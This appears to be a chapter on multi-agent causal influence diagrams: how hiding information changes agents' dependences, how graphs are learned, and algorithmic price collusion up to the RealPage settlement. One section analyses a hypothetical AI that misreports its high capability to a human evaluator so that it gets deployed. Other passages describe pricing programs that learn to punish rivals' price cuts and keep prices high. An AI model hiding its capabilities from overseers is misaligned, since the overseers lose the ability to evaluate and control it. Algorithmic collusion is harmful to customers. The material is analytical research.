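This assumes that the worker's policy covers both temperaments and doesn't reveal which one the worker has. If each worker wrote a program after learning their temperament, hard-working and lazy workers might submit different programs. The choice of program would then be an action that the firm observes, so the graph would need an information edge for it. Hiding the degree would no longer be enough, because the firm would have to know which workers submit which programs.

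## What must be known about who observes what?

The examples so far supplied the graph, but in practice a designer has to draw it, and a wrong graph can lead to the wrong cut. The tests for relevance require every variable that matters, every arrow between those variables, and agents who share a correct model of the game, but they don't require the probabilities or payoffs.

Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the parameters of the game it is playing, which they call a *common prior assumption*. A designer can run the tests without knowing what share of workers is hard-working, but the firm must know that share to choose well.

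A designer can leave out a cause that affects only one variable, because that variable's probabilities already allow for it. A cause of two variables has to be in the graph because it links them. Suppose a designer keeps workers from knowing their own temperament, and concludes that a degree can no longer be evidence of it. But workers know which of two equally large towns they grew up in, and 3/4 of people from one town are hard-working, compared with 1/4 from the other. If only people from the first town go to university, the firm should hire only graduates. If only people from the second town go, it should hire only people without a degree. The firm still needs to know the worker's policy, because of a path that the designer's graph lacks:

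Worker's rule → University ← Town → Temperament → Firm's payoff

### Missing arrows and extra arrows

An arrow from Temperament to the firm's payoff allows temperament to affect the payoff but doesn't require it to. Leaving the arrow out rules out a direct effect, whatever numbers the model uses. One observed effect is enough to justify drawing the arrow, but to justify leaving it out, the designer has to rule out every way the effect could occur.

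Drawing an information edge commits the designer to more than drawing other arrows does, because the tests assume the agent sees the edge's source exactly, which can close a path. Mistakes about these edges are also hard to notice. As Everitt and colleagues point out, one can add or remove an information edge without changing any of the game's numbers, which describe only chance and utility variables. A designer could therefore measure every probability and payoff correctly and still be wrong about who sees what.

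Cutting an information channel can fail if the designer's graph omits another one. Suppose a designer hides degrees from the firm but doesn't realise that the firm still sees grades. As before, only hard-working graduates get high grades. The designer's graph has no open path from the worker's rule to the firm's payoff, so the designer expects the firm to hire everyone and every worker to get 5. In the real game, there is also an equilibrium in which all hard-working workers go to university and the firm rejects everyone with low grades. Hard-working workers then get 4 and lazy ones get 0.

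Including an information edge that doesn't exist can hide a dependence. If a designer mistakenly thinks that the follower sees the leader's move, the designer's graph has no open path from the leader's rule to the follower's payoff. The designer then wrongly concludes that the follower doesn't need to know the leader's policy. Drawing a direct information edge when the follower's view is slightly unreliable leads to the same mistake.

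So drawing an arrow whenever one is in doubt isn't always cautious, because an extra arrow can hide the fact that agent B's rule at some decision depends on another agent's rule. The table shows when this can happen.

| Doubtful arrow | Can it hide a dependence under s-reachability? | Under best-response reachability? |
|---|---|---|
| Into a chance or utility variable | No | No |
| Into any other decision | No | No |
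| Into B's decision | Yes | No |

Arrows of the first two kinds don't change what B observes at the decision, so they can add paths and can open colliders, but they can't close an open path. An arrow into B's decision adds an observation, which can close a path if the observed variable is the middle of a chain or fork on that path. Such closures don't matter under best-response reachability, because only forward routes count and adding arrows never removes one.

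A designer who uses s-reachability can therefore draw all doubtful arrows of the first two kinds, as long as they don't create a loop. For doubtful information edges into B's decision, the only safe approach is to test every combination of including and omitting them, which means 32 graphs for five edges. With extra arrows, the tests may still show dependences that don't exist, and the designer may hide information for no reason.

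### Cuts that some agents don't know about

An agent that doesn't know about a cut has no reason to change its policy. Fox gives the example of a supply chain, where the effect of a disruption at one company depends on whether the others know about it and adapt.

If a designer hides degrees from the firm without telling the workers, the workers may keep paying for degrees. Their mistake doesn't affect the firm's choice, because hiring everyone is best whatever workers do, and therefore whatever they believe.

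If the designer instead kept workers from knowing their own temperament and didn't tell the firm, a degree would no longer be evidence of temperament, but the firm would still treat it as possible evidence and try to work out which workers get one. Cutting what an agent itself observes can make that agent independent even if nobody else knows about the cut, but a cut anywhere else works only if the agent knows about it.

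Regulators usually announce their cuts. Hammond and colleagues model a proposed ban on insurers charging new and existing customers different prices. In their model, the ban removes the information edge from the customer's current insurer to each firm's price, and the firms can adapt because they would know about the ban before setting prices. The firms could still look up who their customers are, so the edge is gone only if the regulator can enforce the ban.

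What an agent believes about others' observations can matter more than what the others see. If the leader wrongly thinks the follower can see its move, it plays B. A follower who knows about this mistake plays R, and they get 3 and 2, just as if the move were visible. If the follower can see the move but the leader thinks it can't, the leader plays T, the follower plays L, and they get 2 and 1.

### Shared uncertainty

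Agents can be unsure about the game and still share a correct model of it. In the 1960s, John Harsanyi showed how to treat uncertainty about a game as uncertainty about a chance variable within a larger game. Each agent has a *type*, which represents its private information about its payoffs and beliefs, and all agents agree on the prior probability of each combination of types.

The same method works for uncertainty about who observes what. Suppose a camera shows the follower the leader's move, but works only with probability *c*. The leader doesn't know whether it is working. We add one chance variable to the graph for whether the camera works and another for the screen, which shows T, B or nothing. The follower sees only the screen.

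Playing B lowers the leader's payoff by 1, but raises it by 2 if it changes the follower's response from L to R. The move can change the response only when the camera works, so the leader should play B if 2*c is above 1. A camera that works more than half the time is therefore enough to produce the same outcome as a visible move. This camera does less damage than one that sometimes shows the wrong move, because the follower can't mistake a blank screen for a sighting of T.

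The follower needs to know the leader's policy only when the screen is blank, but the path in this graph from that policy through the leader's move to the follower's payoff is always open, because the follower sees the screen and not the move. A graph of variables can't represent an independence that holds for only some values of a variable. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that game trees are a more natural choice in such cases, though one can store the missing detail in the probabilities of each variable. The graph also can't represent an independence that depends on particular payoffs, as when a prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other prisoner does.

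Several extensions of influence diagrams represent what agents believe about each other. Interactive influence diagrams take one agent's standpoint, and that agent assigns probabilities to possible models of the other agents. Gal and Pfeffer's networks of influence diagrams (2008) link several diagrams to represent agents' beliefs about the game and each other's beliefs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) note in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that these networks still assume a common prior over types, and they propose a model that doesn't.

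### When agents disagree about the game

Foxabbott and colleagues describe an AI system that misunderstands how a human is evaluating it. The system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise, and it reports one or the other. The human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying a system that told the truth, −5 for deploying one that lied and 0 for not deploying it. The human can see the system's capability directly, so the human's best policy is to deploy it only if its report is true, and the system's best response is to tell the truth.

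But the system believes that the human can't see its capability and that the human only wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system. In this imagined game, the human gets 1 from deploying a system with low capability and −5 from deploying one with high capability. In one equilibrium, the system always reports low capability and the human deploys it when it does, which gives the human 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. The system therefore hides its capability when it is high, and the real human notices the lie and doesn't deploy it. This combination of policies isn't an equilibrium of either game.

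The two games also have different relevance graphs. In the imagined game, the human sees only the report, like a firm that sees only degrees, and needs to know the system's policy to interpret it. In the real game, the human sees both the report and the capability, so the system's policy is irrelevant under s-reachability. The system's mistakes about what the human sees and wants make it wrong about which dependences exist.

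No common prior could produce these beliefs. If both agents had started from a shared prior that gave the real game any chance, the system would still think that game possible, but it is certain that it isn't playing it. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that beliefs consistent with a common prior make up a negligible part of all possible combinations of beliefs. That result is about the mathematical space of beliefs and doesn't measure how often real agents disagree in this way. Agents that learn from the same records may well form similar beliefs.

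Predicting what agents will do is also harder without a common prior. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists if the set of possible games is finite and agents remember what they knew and did. But such an equilibrium may require the system to expect the imagined human to act at random, even though it believes this human is rational.

They therefore propose a method that starts from the deepest belief and works outwards. Suppose the system thinks that the human expects it to tell the truth:

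1. The imagined human would deploy the system only if it reported low capability.
2. The system therefore always reports low capability.
3. The real human predicts this, and deploys the system only if the report is true.

The system's report depends on which belief one starts from. If the system thought that the human expected it always to report the opposite of the truth, the imagined human would deploy it only after a report of high capability, so the system would always report high capability. The real human's policy would be the same under either starting belief, because it doesn't depend on the system's policy.

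When agents disagree about the graph, a designer can still use the relevance tests, but has to test each agent's decision on the graph that agent believes in. Foxabbott and colleagues' model has no single graph for the whole situation, so the designer can't read all the dependences off one graph.

### Learning the graph by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how experiments could reveal the graph. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

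Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left one otherwise, so the mouse chooses right. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, a mouse that learns of the change will choose left. The mouse's decision rule therefore depends on the mechanism that determines its position.

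The experimenter finds every such dependence by taking each pair of mechanisms in turn, changing one while holding all mechanisms outside the pair fixed, and checking whether the other responds. A further test separates what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. It responds to changes in the cheese's location because it wants the cheese itself.

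Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent's decision rule responds to a mechanism in some such experiment exactly when s-reachability predicts it. A designer can therefore use the experiment to check whether a cut has worked. In the job market with hidden degrees, the designer could make workers follow one rule for many rounds, then another, and see whether the firm's hiring rule changes. If only the hard-working go to university, a firm that still sees grades learns to reject people with low grades. If nobody goes, everyone has low grades and the firm learns to hire them. Such a change would show that the firm still observes something that depends on the worker's choice.

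Finding no change is weaker evidence. If grades are almost random, the firm hires everyone under both rules, even though it would respond to more informative grades. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Discovering what an agent sees requires the same assumption. If a firm hires everyone, its behaviour doesn't show whether it ignores degrees or can't see them.

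The experiment can also mislead a designer who leaves out a variable. Suppose the firm sees only grades, and the experiment omits grades. Changing a worker's education or temperament then changes the firm's decision, so the designer would draw arrows from both to Hire, as if the firm saw both exactly. In that graph, the worker's rule is irrelevant to the firm's under s-reachability, but in the real game it is relevant. The designer could notice the mistake by also changing the worker's rule, because the firm would respond in a way the graph doesn't predict.

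### What the experiment requires and what it misses

The experimenter must be able to change each mechanism separately and repeat the game often enough for the agents to learn about the change and settle on a new policy. Measuring a policy exactly would take infinitely many rounds. The job market game has five variables and five mechanisms, so there are 90 ordered pairs to check, and each pair may need to be checked under many settings of the other variables and mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient procedures exist, but these usually require further assumptions.

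The agents also have to play optimally in every situation and break ties consistently. Otherwise the experimenter might mistake a switch between two equally good policies for a response to the change.

Many computer programs don't meet these conditions because their policies are fixed once training ends. A trained program won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but rerunning the training process would produce a different program. Kenton and colleagues therefore usually count the training process as part of the agent. Similarly, a thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. A designer who wants to test a cut would therefore need to retrain the programs after every change.

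The method also treats a human and a robot as a single agent if they share the same payoff. It can miss an agent whose action doesn't affect its own payoff. Such an agent might still benefit from choosing a rule that others can see and respond to, but Kenton and colleagues' assumptions exclude this.

Whether a variable counts as a decision or a payoff depends on which other variables are in the model. If the designer omits an agent's payoff, the method labels the causes of that payoff as the agent's goals. If the designer omits a decision, the method labels the effects of that decision as decisions. The designer therefore has to know before starting which variables to include.

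### Can a designer know the graph?

One argument for the method is that causal structure is the least one can know and still work out agents' incentives. Suppose all hard-working people go to university, no lazy people do, and the firm hires exactly the hard-working. Hiring records would look the same whether the firm responded to degrees or to temperament. But getting a degree would help an applicant get a job, and hiding degrees would change the firm's decisions, only if the firm responded to degrees. Telling the two cases apart requires changing what applicants do or what the firm sees. A designer who finds a causal graph too demanding can't avoid the problem by using a method that relies on correlations alone.

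The objection is that people seldom know the causal structure of real systems. Kenton and colleagues write that modellers often assume it without much justification. One of their examples is a content recommender whose payoff is the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues concluded from a graph of this system that it had no incentive to influence users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that the graph fits two different systems. If the user model comes from data on how past users reacted to recommendations, a change in those reactions changes the predicted clicks, and the system adapts its recommendations. If the designers built the model another way, the original conclusion may hold.

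The ambiguity arises because the graph doesn't show whether the mechanism behind the system's payoff depends on the mechanism behind users' reactions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only if the mechanisms of chance and utility variables don't respond to other mechanisms.

In another example, a learning program has two parts, a *critic* that predicts the reward from each action and an *actor* that chooses the action with the highest prediction. A modeller who overlooks the actor and draws only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude from the graph that the program has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward. Drawing both parts as agents, or the whole program as a single agent, avoids this mistake.

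These examples show that even specialists can draw a plausible graph that supports the wrong conclusion. But a designer doesn't always need to know the whole graph. To establish that the worker's policy is irrelevant to the firm's, the designer only needs to know that the worker's choice doesn't affect the firm's payoff or anything the firm observes. There is then no open path under either test, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. The designer still has to trace everything the worker's choice affects, but doesn't need to know what determines temperament, what else the firm sees or how workers decide.

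## What happens when pricing algorithms cannot see their rivals' past prices?

Most of the games so far are played only once, but sellers in the same market set prices repeatedly, and each can respond to the other's past prices. Regulators worry that pricing programs could use this ability to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Hiding past prices from the programs seems like a natural remedy, and economists have simulated markets with and without that information.

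### Two periods of pricing

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) gives a small example in which Alice and Bob sell the same product. It costs them nothing to make, and each charges either 2 or 0.5. The total number of units customers buy is 3 minus the lower price. They buy from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. The table lists Alice's profit first.

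| | Bob charges 2 | Bob charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice charges 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.25 |
| Alice charges 0.5 | 1.25, 0 | 0.625, 0.625 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, each seller earns more by charging the low price whatever the other charges, but both would earn more if both charged 2.

In a two-period diagram of this market, each price has arrows to both sellers' profits in the same period. Each seller remembers both first-period prices, so four information edges run from those prices to the two second-period prices. Bob's first-period price can therefore change Alice's second-period price, which affects Bob's second-period profit. By s-reachability, Alice's rule for the second period is relevant to Bob's rule for the first.

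If both sellers know the second period is the last, Alice has no reason to reward Bob in it, because her best price by then is 0.5. But if there may always be another period, each seller can charge 2 as long as both did so in the previous period, and 0.5 otherwise. A seller who undercuts then gains 0.25 once and loses 0.375 in every later period, so undercutting isn't profitable if the chance of another period is always at least 40%.

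If we cut all four information edges, a seller's first price can't affect anyone's second price. Neither seller can then reward or punish the other for its first price, so both charge 0.5.

Hiding past prices does not remove the dependence within each period, because a rival's current price still affects a seller's sales. This dependence runs through the consequences of prices, along a path with no information edge. It does not show up in the example because 0.5 is always the best price there. If the sellers could also charge 1, Bob's best price would be 1 when Alice charges 2, and 0.5 when she charges 1.

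### What a seller's own sales reveal

Hiding Alice's price from Bob may achieve nothing if he still sees his own sales. Suppose he charged 2. He can infer that Alice also charged 2 if he sold half a unit, or that she charged 0.5 if he sold nothing. He can then reward and punish her as before. George Stigler argued in 1964 that sellers can detect secret price cuts in this way.

When demand varies, Bob's sales are a less reliable sign of whether Alice undercut him. If no customers come in one period out of ten, he can't tell whether a period without sales was due to Alice's price or bad luck. A policy of cutting his price permanently after any period without sales would end the high prices the first time no customers came.

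In Green and Porter's 1984 model, firms choose how much to produce and see the market price but not each other's output, so a low price may mean that a rival produced more or that demand fell. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) describes the solution. Firms hold back output while the price stays above a threshold, and start a temporary price war when the price falls below it. The price war has to follow weak demand too, because otherwise a firm could produce more and blame the low price on demand.

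If weak demand tends to last, hiding Alice's price also makes Bob's best policy depend on hers. Bob's next price should depend on how many customers he expects. After poor sales, he needs to know how often Alice undercuts him to judge whether demand is weak or she undercut him. When he could see her price, he could judge this without knowing her pricing rule.

### Programs that remember the last prices

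Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which each seller was a *Q-learning* program. Such a program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After each period, it moves the estimate for the price it charged towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of its best option in the next situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. In these simulations, random trials became rarer over time.

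A situation consisted of both sellers' prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 estimates for each program. The programs had no instructions to collude and could not communicate. In nearly all runs their behavior stabilized, usually after hundreds of thousands of periods.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what the sellers would earn as a single monopoly. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning settings and ran each one 1,000 times. Average profits were between 70% and 90%.

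The programs could earn high profits without punishing price cuts if they had failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. To test for punishment, the researchers let the programs settle and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, it dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. In most cases, prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The response made the forced cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

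The programs also played close to optimally against each other. In the most closely examined settings, both programs played a best response in about half the runs. On average, a program lost only 0.2% of its profit by not playing a best response. Poor learning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the high prices.

When the programs could no longer remember past prices, their profits fell to slightly above what the limited choice of prices would produce by itself. The programs could not charge exactly the competitive price, and rounding it up to the next available one would give profits of about 12%. Profits also fell, to 16%, when the programs remembered past prices but gave much less weight to the future. Both results are what we would expect if the threat of later punishment was keeping prices high.

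In this experiment, the programs could see neither their own past prices nor their rival's. This reduced the number of estimates each program had to learn from 3,375 to 15, so the same number of random trials would test each estimate far more often. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing the price information from the effect of an easier learning problem.

### Programs that see only the market price

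Regulators may not be able to hide everything that a rival's behaviour affects. Calzolari and colleagues tested hiding only some of it, and mention suppressing information about rivals as one possible way to prevent algorithmic collusion.

In a market like Green and Porter's, two programs each chose a quantity based only on the previous period's market price. Demand was randomly high or low, so for about a third of the possible prices, the price and a program's own output weren't enough to determine the other's output. The table compares their average profits, on the same scale as before, with those of programs that saw both past quantities.

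| What the programs see | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both past quantities | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Past market price only | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Random demand lowers profits by 4.4 points when the programs see quantities, and by 13.4 points when they see only the price. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference of about 9 points to the programs having less information about each other. When they made demand vary more, they estimated this effect at about 17 points, but profits were still 72%.

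With constant demand, the programs earned higher profits when they saw less. They could still detect that one of them had produced more, because the price revealed the total quantity. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that the smaller table may have let each program learn more thoroughly, or that simpler strategies may have been easier to coordinate.

The programs stored only one period of data, so they couldn't track how long a price war had lasted. They learned to produce more after a low price, but slightly less than would keep the price that low. The price therefore rose a little each period, the programs produced less in response, and the price war faded out. When the researchers forced one program to produce more, the other punished it with a price war of this kind. The punishment was harsher when demand was low, because the price then fell too far for demand alone to explain.

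### Programs that remember no prices

Programs without memory don't always end up near the competitive outcome. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which short-sighted programs without memory restricted output even more than others did. Programs that can't see past prices can't punish rivals, so something other than punishment must have kept output low.

Banchio and Mantegazza explain how this can happen. Suppose Alice and Bob use Q-learning programs with only two estimates each, one for charging 2 and one for charging 0.5. For simplicity, each estimate concerns only the current period's profit. The programs may then go through a cycle:

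1. Both charge 2 and earn 1. In occasional trials of 0.5, a program earns 1.25, so its estimate for 0.5 rises until it is the higher of the two.
2. One program switches to 0.5. The other now sells nothing at 2, and its estimate for 2 soon falls below its estimate for 0.5, so it switches too.
3. Both now earn 0.625, and their estimates for 0.5 fall towards that.
4. The programs rarely try 2 during this time, so their estimates for 2 hardly change. Once the estimates for 0.5 are lower, both programs go back to 2.

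Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. Neither program reacts to the other's price, but that price affects its profits, so the two programs' profit estimates tend to move together. Each program mostly tries the high price when the other is also charging it, and therefore overestimates what the high price earns.

More frequent random trials weaken the effect. In another of Banchio and Mantegazza's examples, two players each have $2 and can put it into a shared pool, which grows by 80% before they split it equally. Each player always earns more by keeping the money. The programs are certain to learn this only if they choose at random about 70% of the time, while studies of Q-learning in games usually use 10% or less. The calculation assumes that both programs start with the same estimates, but similar cycles appear in simulations without this assumption.

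In one sense, these programs do have a memory, because their estimates summarise past profits, which the rival's prices affected. If we add the estimates to the graph, a path runs from Alice's first price through Bob's profit and his program's estimates to his second price. Removing only the direct edges from past prices to later prices would leave this path open, and closing it would stop the program from learning.

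Giving the programs more information can work better. Suppose that after each period, each program also calculates what the other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updates both estimates. While both charge 0.5, each then learns that charging 2 would earn nothing, so the cycle can't restart. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that both programs settle on 0.5. The result extends to a market with 100 possible prices, where programs that update every estimate equally fast end up at a competitive price.

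But to make this calculation, a program needs to know the rival's last price or have some other way to work out the sales it would have made. Hiding past prices could therefore lower prices when programs use them to punish rivals, but keep prices high when programs use them to learn to compete.

Later findings on the effect of memory also conflict. According to *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), high prices among programs without memory can persist in the short run but are certain to disappear eventually if the programs explore enough. *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024) simulated sellers that charge different prices to different customer groups. In those simulations, programs that remembered the last period's prices colluded much less than programs without memory, the opposite of what Calvano and colleagues found.

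Part of the disagreement is over what "collusion" means. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for prices sustained by rewards and punishments, while *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses it for any prices above the competitive level. Customers pay too much in either case, but only the first kind depends on observing what a rival did.

Whether pricing programs collude also depends on which program sellers use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews studies in which Q-learning programs stopped colluding once they explored enough, and notes that there is little evidence that real sellers commonly use Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a program can't learn to collude while its rival sets prices entirely at random, because such a rival never punishes anything. The program can learn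 this kind of collusion only after its rival starts to behave predictably.

Sellers can also end up charging high prices by ignoring each other. If two sellers happen to raise their prices at the same time, each loses few customers, because the alternative has become more expensive too. A seller that doesn't account for its rival will conclude that customers don't care much about price, and will keep its own price high. Calvano and colleagues mention earlier work that found this kind of "collusion by mistake". *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) studies the same problem with sellers that learn independently.

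The sellers' prices may also be linked if both sellers use the same AI model. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* cites a result by Cao and Hu (2026) that a shared model can produce prices above the competitive level. In the graph, the model is a common cause of both prices, so they can move together even if neither seller observes anything about the other.

### The RealPage settlement

The United States has used a court order to cut an information channel between competing landlords. In August 2024, the Department of Justice brought an antitrust suit against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents. The department alleged that the software relied on private information that landlords shared, and had features that limited rent decreases and aligned prices among competitors.

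The two sides agreed on a settlement in November 2025. In the statement that accompanied it, the Department of Justice (2025) distinguishes between two uses of data:

- **Recommending a rent:** with limited exceptions, the software may not use private data from competing properties when it recommends a rent for a particular building.
- **Training the models behind the recommendations:** RealPage may use private data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a lease that is still in effect.

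According to the law firm Reed Smith, the settlement bars RealPage from getting around the first restriction by combining or anonymising the data. *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (Real Estate News, 2025) reports that RealPage must also stop using geographic models that cover an area smaller than a state. The company pays no financial penalty under the settlement.

A federal judge approved the agreement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage consented without a trial and without admitting anything (Department of Justice, 2025, *Proposed Final Judgment*), so the court never had to decide whether the software had raised rents.

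RealPage argued that the federal settlement left nothing to decide in several states' antitrust claims. The states asked the court to reject this argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court had approved a settlement of nearly $360 million in a separate case brought by renters.

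In the graph, the first restriction removes an arrow from competitors' private data to the recommended rent. The second leaves a slower route, in which old data shapes the model that recommends the rent. A delay makes punishment less effective. Suppose one seller in Alice and Bob's market responds to a price cut only after 12 periods. The other seller can then gain 0.25 from undercutting in each of those periods before losing 0.375 in each later one. To deter undercutting, the chance of another period has to be about 93% instead of 40%. Landlords who set rents every month and expect to compete for years would still meet that condition. But a statewide model would probably respond very little to one landlord's rent cut, however old the data.

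Landlords can still see the rents that competitors advertise, and they can infer something about the competition from their own vacancies. Many may also keep using the same software. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports the North Carolina attorney general's allegation that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, went further than the federal order requires and agreed, in a settlement with several states, not to use RealPage to set rents at all, which removes the shared pricing software as well as the shared data.

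Before the judge approved the federal settlement, the American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked the Department of Justice to explain two of these remaining links. It wanted to know how much of property owners' input data the software may still use to recommend rents, and how the settlement would keep RealPage from setting common pricing rules for competing landlords.
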